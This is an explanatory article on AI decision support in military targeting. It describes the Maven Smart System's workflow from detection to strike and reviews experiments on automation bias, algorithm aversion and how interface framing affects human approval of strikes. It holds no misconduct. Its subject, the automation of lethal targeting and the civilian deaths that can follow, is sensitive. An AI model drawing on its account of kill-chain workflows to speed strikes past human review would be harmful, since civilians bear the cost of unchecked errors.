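# How interface design and framing shape human judgement in military AI decision support

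## What are these systems, and what does the person using them do?

An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and gives a person information, rankings or recommendations, while the decision formally stays with that person. Armed forces use these systems to plan supply and maintenance and, increasingly, for targeting, which means finding enemy forces and deciding which to attack and how. The person using the system, called the operator, seldom sees the target directly and learns about it through an interface, which is the set of maps, labels, scores, text, buttons and alerts that display the system's output and let the operator respond. Psychologists, engineers and lawyers study whether the interface's design, and the wording and order of the information it presents, affect decisions about lethal force.

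Computers assisted military decisions long before machine learning. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a fixed rule that always produces the same output for the same input. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. Some collect and present data, others forecast what an enemy may do or recommend a course of action, and many combine these functions. With a ranked list of strikes, an operator starts from a proposed answer instead of having to work out what to do from a map.

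Once switched on, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Decision support, by contrast, keeps a human "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot proceed to a strike without a person's approval. (A person "on the loop" only supervises, and can step in to stop the system.) The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons depends partly on how an armed force sets up its software. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, by Rozouvan for the defence publisher Janes, reports a May 2026 interview with Polly Scully, UK defence lead at the American data company Palantir. She said that a human stays in the loop but that the company's system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal bounds.

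### The Maven Smart System

Nadibaidze and colleagues discuss several of these systems, including Israel's Gospel and Lavender. More of the interface is visible in the US military's Maven Smart System, because officials have demonstrated it in public. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to analyse drone video with computer-vision software. By 2019, American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

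*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, gives a detailed public account of the software. It draws on official demonstrations, press reports, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* is an unofficial transcript of a talk at a Palantir event in March 2026, in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software. Both accounts show the software as its owners and makers want to present it.

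Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps extended access to commands at every level from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and Poland signed a contract for the software in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Many of these users may never handle a target, because the system has spread into logistics, supply-chain and budget data (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In early 2026, the U.S. Army was developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who will operate the system.

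### The targeting cycle, step by step

The targeting cycle runs from finding and identifying a target, through legal and command review, to the strike and its assessment. Soldiers often call the strike sequence within it the kill chain. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes who does what, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what consequences various strikes would have. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for flying units.

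Before Maven, people did this work on eight or nine separate systems, by Stanley's count, and moved detections between them by hand. His picture of an operations centre during an exercise showed whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. Maven brings most of the chain into one interface.

The software combines many data feeds on a single map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's book, as cited by CSIS. The feeds can include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and the operator switches layers on and off. Computer-vision models search the imagery for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The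 analyst checks the model's label against the image and confirms or corrects it.

*Nominating and sorting.* In Stanley's demonstration, the user turns a detection into a candidate target with three clicks ("left click, right click, left click"). The detection then appears on a workbench, a board with a column for each stage of the process. According to Flecto's summary of the screens, which no official document confirms, the columns are deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete. Staff plan deliberate targets in advance, while dynamic targets turn up during an operation. *Target Workbench* (2023), a Palantir sales brochure, describes a product of this type. Operators can sort and group targets, attach photographs and documents, and move targets between columns while the software logs each change. Alerts can flag intelligence that is going out of date. At this stage, people decide whether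 a detection should be a target and which targets come first.

The brochure also describes access controls that limit each user to certain columns. An imagery analyst might see only "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". This is ordinary security practice, but it means the officer who approves a target may know the imagery only through what someone else attached to the entry.

People reviewing a proposed strike receive a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts civilian deaths and destruction. The lawyer advises and the commander decides. Palantir's brochure describes two features that support this review. An armed force can set which approvals a sensitive target requires, and the board can use the no-strike list to show protected places near the target. In Flecto's transcript of a ten-minute talk at a company event, Stanley never mentions legal review. The public demonstration therefore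 doesn't show how the software presents a legal objection or an estimate of civilian deaths, though such a short talk is weak evidence of practice in a headquarters.

*Pairing the target with a weapon.* Once a target is on the board, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, vehicles or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them and picks one. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel among the constraints shown to the user. Its examples do not include expected harm to civilians, which Nadibaidze and colleagues list among the factors decision support can weigh when a commander chooses a weapon.

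*Passing the order.* The user can order the strike from the same interface. A Palantir representative gave Janes an example in which the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Rozouvan reports that in trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. A person still acts in both examples, but a soldier near the target may be able to see it at that moment, whereas the pilot may have little information beyond the message.

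*Assessing.* Sensors monitor the site after the strike, and staff record its effects. In Flecto's summary, the demonstration ended with an entry that listed the target as more than 95 percent destroyed, with no collateral damage. In a war, someone has to establish such a result from imagery that may not show who was inside a building.

### Judgement before the approval

The final approval is the most visible human act in this sequence, but much of the judgement comes earlier. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. They, along with commanders, lawyers and engineers, settle questions before any box appears on the approving officer's screen.

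One choice is which data to use. A model that learned from images of desert roads may do badly in a city, and a feed that nobody connected can't be used to check the others. Another choice is the threshold. A detection model typically gives each object a score, and someone chooses the score above which an object gets a box. Raising the threshold leaves analysts fewer false boxes to dismiss but also hides more real launchers. The operator may know nothing about this setting, even though it determines which detections they see and judge.

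Commanders also write lists. A high-payoff target list names the kinds of target whose loss would most help the mission, and in Palantir's workbench it sets out what users can add to the board. A no-strike list names what forces must not attack. Rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom forces may use their weapons, limit what anyone may approve. Ranking weapons also involves judgement, since a recommender that prioritises speed will suggest a different aircraft from one that prioritises fuel.

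An attack on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 shows how much a strike can depend on such earlier work. According to Defense One, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people there. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to an adjacent military base and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target. Defense One concludes that targeting had moved too fast for staff to verify. The reported facts could also be explained more simply by the record itself, which had been wrong for about a decade and would have led a slow process that trusted it to the same target. Speed would still matter, because it leaves less time to recheck the record.

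Whether Maven played a part in that strike is unknown. In the opinion piece *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, Bivens takes official silence as confirmation that it did. This silence is weak evidence, since armed forces keep quiet about their targeting methods for many reasons.

### Why armed forces want these systems

The oldest argument for these systems is that there is more data than staff can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the firm's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that his people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven now processes text as well as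 video, about 6 million pages a day according to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). It does this partly with large language models, which produce text in response to text.

Officials mention speed more than any other benefit. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise. He added that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them (Breaking Defense, 2025). Speed matters because a mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, and a side that decides faster can hit it before it moves.

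Fewer people can do the work, too. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people, where the earlier cell had drawn on more than 2,000. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats this as the model for speeding up other staff work, such as ammunition resupply. However, the comparison is between exercises and a war, and CSIS, which also relies on it, does not report how many of the cell's identifications were correct. At Whitworth's figure of 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision.

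The strongest moral argument for these systems is that they might identify targets better than people do. Stanley points out that people who stare at video for 16 hours get tired and miss things. A map that shows no-strike sites beside the target could prevent an error that someone with a printout would make. Whitworth, quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues, has claimed that models at the agency he directs "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. CSIS goes further and writes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgement, but it supports this with figures on speed and staffing, not accuracy. The claim may be true, but settling it would take a record of right and wrong identifications, with and without the software, under similar conditions.

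### What critics fear

Critics of these systems question the value of human approval, but rarely dispute that a person gives it. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a worry that people will become "rubber stamps" who cannot critically evaluate a recommendation, especially when events move fast. They also caution against the word "support", because it presumes that the software strengthens human judgement when it may sometimes weaken it.

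The task is harder when several systems each handle one stage, because an officer may then approve a result that no single person has followed from start to finish. Errors in the data also pass from one stage to the next. Reuters reports that United Nations expert panels have warned that models absorb bias from their training data, but that warning concerned targeting without human intervention, which is not how Maven works.

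Bivens also objects to the language. Stanley talks about how to "action that target", which Bivens replaces with blowing it up or killing it. Bivens argues that Maven now does mental work that people used to do. Stanley would accept part of that description. One of the nine questions he asks about any proposed use of AI is how far it reduces human input, and he also says the aim is to make decision-makers better at their work, not to replace them. Letting software search the video need not weaken anyone's judgement about a strike. If the software also supplies the identification, the priority and the weapon, the person has less left to judge, and the quality of the decision depends more on when that person chooses to rely on the machine.

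### Terms for relying on a machine

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, and it covers two kinds of error. An analyst commits an error of commission if the software draws a box around a fuel truck and labels it a missile launcher, and the analyst accepts the label when they could have seen the difference in the video. An analyst commits an error of omission if the software fails to box a launcher under trees, and the analyst, who would have found it in unmarked video, misses it because they look only at the boxes.

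Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting or discounting good advice because it comes from a machine. An operator might dismiss a correct alert that a building is on the no-strike list, even though they would have stopped the strike if a colleague had given the same warning. Distrusting the software therefore doesn't guarantee caution, and it can lead to civilian deaths just as trusting it too much can.

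Designers and trainers hope for calibrated reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. An operator might accept the model's vehicle labels in open desert at noon, where it seldom errs, but study the video closely in a crowded town at dusk. To do this, operators have to know where the model fails, which they can learn only from the interface, training or experience.

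A high approval rate is not enough to tell which of these is happening. If a system is right about 95 of 100 targets, one officer might reject the five mistakes while another rejects five correct targets at random. Both approve 95, but the second officer approves all five mistakes. Telling the two apart requires knowing the truth about each target, which is much easier in a laboratory than in a war.

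Framing is how an interface words, orders, compares and emphasises the same facts. If nine in ten matches of a certain kind are correct, a label can read "90 percent match: missile launcher" or "1 in 10 such matches is something else". A screen can put the collateral damage estimate above or below the target's military value. In each case, neither version is false, and the designer has to choose one.

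## Do people defer to the machine or distrust it?

Legal and ethical writing on military AI often assumes that officers will defer to targeting software until their approval becomes a formality. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that writers repeat this assumption without testing it and overlook algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on machines that people often show when the risks are high. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example from 1988 when, by their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

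Five recent experiments tested how people respond to a machine's advice about a target. In one, people changed most of their answers when a robot contradicted them. In another, cadets showed no sign of using the software's labels. In a third, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine. The experiments used different people, tasks and measures, which explains much of the disagreement among their results.

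### When people can't be sure what they saw

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found the most deference. The researchers ran a simulated drone mission with 135 undergraduates. Before it began, the students saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also told them that civilians would die if they spared an enemy, so refusing to fire was also risky.

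Each of the 12 trials began with eight grey aerial photographs of buildings, shown for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a tick, meaning enemy fighters, and four carried a tilde, meaning civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot then gave its own verdict, after which the student answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and had said that the decisions were the student's. In fact it analysed no images, and it contradicted the student in half the trials regardless of whether the student was right.

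When the robot agreed, students kept their first identification 98.8 percent of the time. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their decision about the missile went against their first identification in 61.9 percent.

Students' first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but when the robot disagreed, their final accuracy was 53.8 percent. The drop was large because the robot disagreed at random and students were usually right, so its disagreements were usually wrong. Students would have stayed at about 72 percent if they had always kept their first answer, and fallen to about 28 percent if they had always switched to the robot's.

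Less confident students were more likely to reverse their answers. Those who did had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. Confidence barely changed after a reversal, so many of these students seem to have changed their answers without being convinced.

The robot stood in the room in half of the sessions, and in the other half the students saw it as a life-sized projection. This made no detectable difference to their decisions. A second experiment, with 423 American adults online, varied how human the robot seemed. The group that saw the humanoid reversed their identifications in 67.9 percent of disagreements. The rate was 68.9 percent for a group that saw a box with cameras that spoke in the same way, and 65.1 percent for a group that saw the same box give its verdicts as text. Human-like conversation added about three percentage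 points to a rate that was already high. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The advice was worthless and following it did harm, but participants couldn't know this because nobody told them which answers were right. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who believes the robot is better has a reason to switch, even if the belief is false. The experiment also had no human adviser, so the high switching rates don't show a special trust in machines. People might have switched just as often for a colleague who contradicted them at random.

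The researchers tested the images beforehand to make sure people would be unsure about them but not simply guessing. They write that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they ask for studies with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. Their result applies most directly to an operator who has had a brief look at something ambiguous and can't look again.

### When people can check the answer

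Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study international security, designed a task in which people could usually work out the answer from a picture. Respondents learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Five of the timed rounds were fairly easy. In the five harder ones, the picture sometimes hid one of the three features completely.

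After giving a first answer, the respondent usually received advice and could keep or change the answer. The respondent read that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random. In a control condition, the respondent received no advice and the first answer stood.

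Horowitz and Kahn gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and published the results in 2024. They expected people who knew least about AI to reject its advice, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it more sensibly. They compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Kahn and colleagues report that the results followed this pattern.

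However, the index behind the curve mostly measured exposure to AI, not understanding of it. Experience with AI tools and familiarity with the subject each made up two fifths of the score, and a two-question quiz made up the rest. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents got both questions right. The curve is therefore better evidence about people who have used AI or heard a lot about it than about people who know how it fails.

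In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easy rounds, cadets changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Both groups failed to follow right AI advice, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, at almost the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians.

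The description of the adviser also influenced the cadets. They switched nearly twice as often when the text said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Neither detail made a significant difference among the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since a tested system deserves more confidence than an untested one. In this experiment, though, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. A statement about testing can improve judgement only if it is true, and may otherwise mislead a careful reader.

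### What the cadets' percentages count

Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 seems to include all the easy trials with AI advice, even those in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. The 236 cadets each completed five easy trials, for a total of 1,180, and about 44 percent of trials came with AI advice, which makes about 519.

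Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have been wrong in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials. Cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, which is 3.9 percent of all their trials but 7.8 percent of the trials where the advice was wrong. The same correction doubles the civilians' rate to about 18 percent. Both figures are close to those from the paper's statistical model, which looks only at trials with wrong advice and predicts error rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Wrong advice therefore misled cadets about one time in 12, which is still about half as often as it misled civilians.

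The correction matters more for aversion. The paper counts 229 cases in which cadets rejected correct advice. If about 258 trials gave correct advice, cadets rejected it 89 percent of the time, which is implausible given that they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The 229 probably include cadets who started with the right answer, read advice that confirmed it and had no reason to change their answer.

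The table shows roughly how the trials would divide if the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers.

| First answer | AI advice right (258 trials) | AI advice wrong (258 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Right (77 percent) | 199: advice confirms a right answer | 199: advice contradicts a right answer |
| Wrong (23 percent) | 59: advice could correct a mistake | 59: advice confirms a mistake |

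On this assumption, the cadets agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 229 "rejections" and refused it in only 30. Cadets refused right advice in about half of the 59 trials where it could have corrected a mistake. They followed wrong advice in 20 of the 199 trials where it contradicted a right answer, or 10 percent. They would therefore have been about five times as likely to accept a correction when it was right as when it was wrong.

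The 77 percent comes from untimed practice rounds, and cadets may have done worse under a time limit. If 65 percent of their first answers were right, they would have refused about two thirds of the good corrections and accepted about 12 percent of the bad ones. Either way, the published 44.4 percent does not measure the share of good corrections that cadets refused. The paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias relies on the same counts. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they note that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm.

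Counting switches also misses the trials in the bottom right of the table, where the person and the algorithm make the same mistake. Nobody switches in those trials, so they count neither as automation bias nor as aversion. In war, a good decoy could fool both an analyst and a detection model, and the model's agreement would make the analyst more certain of the mistake. Holbrook's students became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random too.

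The cadets' advantage over the civilians seems real, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy that selects its students, while the civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier. The civilians had also scored only 52 percent in practice, about what guessing would produce. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, but the model doesn't adjust for country or year.

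In comparing errors, the researchers also excluded rounds in which the picture hid a feature completely, because respondents might have had no way to check the advice. The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is therefore established only for rounds in which they could see the right answer themselves.

### When labels make no detectable difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner who used a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, each with a clear view of a stranger carrying either a weapon or a camera or phone. They could fire by clicking a mouse, but had orders to do so only after positively identifying hostile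 intent.

Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels in the style of Athena AI, an object-recognition product, and some of these labels were wrong. A decision counted as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets decided correctly.

Easy decisions may explain why the label had no detectable effect in one of the two series of clips, where the published estimates imply that cadets were right about 95 percent of the time. They don't explain it in the series in which the stranger comes out of a cabin. For the sharper footage in that series, the estimates imply correct decisions in about 93 percent of clips with a rifle but only 29 percent of clips with a camera. (These figures treat the researchers' model as an ordinary logit, a standard model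 for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.) Holding fire was correct in the camera clips, so the mistakes were shots at someone holding a camera. An accurate label might have prevented many of them, but the data contain no sign that it did.

A sample of 81 can miss a moderate effect, especially when the analysis splits it by series and sharpness of footage. One estimate, for unlabelled clips in blurrier footage, fell just short of statistical significance. Dobos and colleagues therefore claim only that labels may have little influence in some circumstances. They suggest that cadets discounted the labels because the briefing had warned that some would be wrong, or because people trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. A warning can't be enough on its own, since Holbrook's robot also told people it could be wrong and they followed it anyway.

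### When the alternative is a human analyst

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested how people respond to military AI and to human sources. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which describes the project, leaves open whether military personnel would defer more to AI, because it seems objective, or to human analysts, because of concerns about AI's limits and who would be accountable for its errors.

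*Black Box Warfare* (2026) appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants used a close replica of an AI decision support system that a military has used for targeting. Of the military studies described here, this one has the largest sample and the interface closest to a real one.

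Participants in the study Shereshevsky describes were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was especially wide when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that the findings come from a single study with clear limitations. His account doesn't give the size of the effect, so the source of the information may have changed many decisions or only a few.

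The researchers also varied how much of the basis for a recommendation participants could see. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show the data or reasons behind the system's output, reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI sources. This suggests that participants were reacting at least partly to a lack of information and not to machines as such. People may assume that training and checking lie behind a human officer's report but not behind an unexplained AI recommendation.

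Closing the gap isn't necessarily an improvement. Participants might have approved more AI-sourced strikes, fewer human-sourced strikes, or both. If they approved more AI-sourced strikes, the benefit depends on whether the extra strikes were sound. Three plausible pieces of evidence can make a wrong target more convincing as well as a right one. If an interface increases approvals for both, it has increased trust without improving judgement.

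The main result has the same problem, because a preference for human sources doesn't show that people catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, whoever proposes them. Officers approve 80 of 100 proposals from human analysts and 60 of 100 from the software, but in neither case can they tell which ones are wrong. On average they approve eight wrong targets from the analysts and six from the software, which is one in ten of those approved either way. Their distrust of the software reduces the number of mistaken strikes only by reducing the total number of strikes.

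Approving fewer strikes matters to the people they would have hit, but an officer can approve fewer and still show automation bias. If only 40 percent of a system's proposals are sound, an officer who approves 60 percent of them relies on the system too much, even if the same officer would have approved 80 percent from a colleague.

### Why the results conflict

People deferred to the machine most when they had the least evidence for their own judgement. The studies can be roughly compared by how often people dropped an answer that the machine contradicted. In Holbrook's two experiments, they did so in 58 and 67 percent of cases. In the aircraft task, if practice scores are a fair guide to first answers, civilians gave up a right answer to wrong AI advice about a third of the time and cadets about a tenth of the time. Dobos's cadets, who could watch the stranger throughout, showed no detectable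 response to labels. Both the participants and the tasks differed between studies, so this ordering can't prove that uncertainty was the cause. Within Holbrook's experiments, though, the participants who switched were the less confident ones.

This makes the cadet studies less reassuring than they first appear. An officer approving a target on a workbench may have only a still image and a short note from an analyst. That officer can check less than a cadet looking at an aircraft's tail, and may be closer to the position of Holbrook's students, who had to rely on half a second of memory.

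High stakes don't produce distrust by themselves, either. Holbrook's participants took the task seriously and knew that an error meant killing innocent people in the simulation, yet most of them followed the robot. One difference is how people can act on their doubts. Holbrook's participants had to call each site enemy or civilian, and the researchers had told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to deaths. Someone reviewing a proposed strike can usually refuse it, which is the obvious way to act on a doubt when many civilians might die. Doubt could therefore make people more likely to follow the machine in an identification task and less likely to follow it in an approval task.

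Some of Holbrook's own data support this reading. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. The researchers suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. This tendency would protect civilians from some false alarms, but it would be less useful to soldiers facing a real missile launcher.

Training may also matter, since the most deferential participants were undergraduates and online volunteers, while the three military groups showed less deference or no detectable deference. A National Intelligence University monograph (2023) describes a similar pattern. In a controlled study, people who rated themselves as non-experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when the recommendations looked different each time, while self-rated experts engaged with sophisticated algorithms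 only grudgingly. However, the recommendations concerned user interface settings, not targets, and self-rated expertise isn't the same as skill. To separate the effects of training from those of the task, researchers would need to give soldiers and civilians the same problem at the same time, with some of it too uncertain to check.

The experiments also measured different acts. Holbrook and Kahn asked people for an answer, gave them advice and recorded whether they switched. Dobos recorded whether people fired, and *Black Box Warfare* recorded whether they were willing to approve a strike. The same person can look deferential on one measure and cautious on another. For example, an analyst might change an identification because the software contradicted it, then refuse to approve the strike because a school is next door.

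*Black Box Warfare* compared human and machine sources, which Holbrook's experiments did not. In the aircraft task, the young civilians switched in 12.1 percent of cases when the adviser was an AI and 11.1 percent when it was human. The cadets switched in 6.5 and 6.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but in the full sample of 9,000, people followed the AI significantly more than the human. Whether people prefer a human source may depend on the task. Spotting the shape of a wing may seem better suited to a computer than weighing a strike that could kill bystanders.

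None of these studies tests errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues say so of their own design, in which respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Holbrook's robot likewise gave a verdict in every trial. An analyst who rejected every false box would score well in a study that measures only whether people change their answers, even if the analyst overlooked a launcher the system had not marked.

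The participants also had little time to form a habit. An operator may see a system give correct advice hundreds of times before it makes a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The suspicion a new user shows in a 12-minute survey may therefore fade over months of good advice.

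### What senior officers say they trust

The people who adopt these systems and set the rules for them are usually much more senior than cadets. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied this senior group in October 2023. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports his survey experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The experiment used a conjoint design, which presents hypothetical systems with randomly varied features to estimate how much each feature affects people's trust.

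In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko describes an experiment that varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technologies to learn which would make service members willing to work with them on the battlefield. The officers who took part trusted AI more in strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was oversight, particularly by international bodies. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko cites similar findings among senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College.

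Lushenko argues that his results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers distinguish between systems when they have time to compare descriptions. But the officers stated their trust in systems they weren't using, and were never given a wrong recommendation to accept or reject. An officer could prefer precise, supervised software and still approve a bad target it proposed. The features that increased trust in the survey might even make such a mistake more likely, if a reputation for precision or a promise of oversight led the officer to check less.

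## How does the display of a recommendation change the decision?

An operator judges military AI from a screen, not from written descriptions like those given to the war-college officers in Lushenko's survey. The screen's designer has already decided how many options appear, whether one has a score or a bright colour, and what happens if nobody responds. Researchers have tested ranked recommendations, highlighting and vetoes in simulated strike missions. The best-known experiments on anchoring, defaults and wording come from other fields, so any estimate of how strongly these affect targeting is an inference.

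### Levels of automation

Engineers often use a ten-level scale, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, to describe how much of a decision a computer takes over. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which engineers call management by consent. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, which they call management by exception. At levels 7 to 10 the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ in how much information it gives the person.

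A human is therefore in the loop only up to level 5, and on the loop at level 6. One system can work at different levels for different steps. Maven's ranking of aircraft for a strike is around level 3, while the software that searches the imagery works at a higher level because it selects which vehicles to box without human input.

### Ranking missiles for a new target

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, tested a ranked recommendation while the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. If an enemy air-defence launcher suddenly switched on its radar, someone would have to choose which missile to divert to it, and therefore which planned target to give up.

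In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave this problem to 64 undergraduates because nobody had yet operated the weapon. The students had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz that six others failed. The display was a sheet of paper with missiles in rows and targets in columns. A number in a cell showed that the missile could reach the target and how much time was left to decide.

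Each student solved one problem with the plain table and one in which circles ranked three candidate missiles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The ranking algorithm weighed time to impact, the priorities of missile and target, and how long the missile could loiter. For half the students, the ranked problem included intelligence that the algorithm couldn't take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

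Students decided significantly faster with the circles, which accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in decision time that other factors did not explain. Their accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the circles (p = .222). Students who saw a wrong recommendation made significantly more errors than those who saw a right one (p = .024) but took no longer to decide, so many of them may not have stopped to consider the conflict between the circle and the briefing.

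The evidence that the circles caused these errors is weaker than it looks. When the recommendation was wrong, the problem was also harder, because the student had to combine the table with the extra intelligence. The paper reports no comparison with students who had the same extra intelligence but no circles. The statistical test is also meant for two answers from the same person, but each student seems to have seen only one ranked problem. Cummings and Guerlain write that the test does not establish cause and effect.

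One explanation uses the decision ladder, a diagram by the engineer Jens Rasmussen of the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. Without a recommendation, the operator has to compare the options and predict what will follow from each. With one, the operator can go straight from the alert to the order. This saves time, but it skips the step at which the operator might have remembered that another target is about to appear or that a missile's communications are failing.

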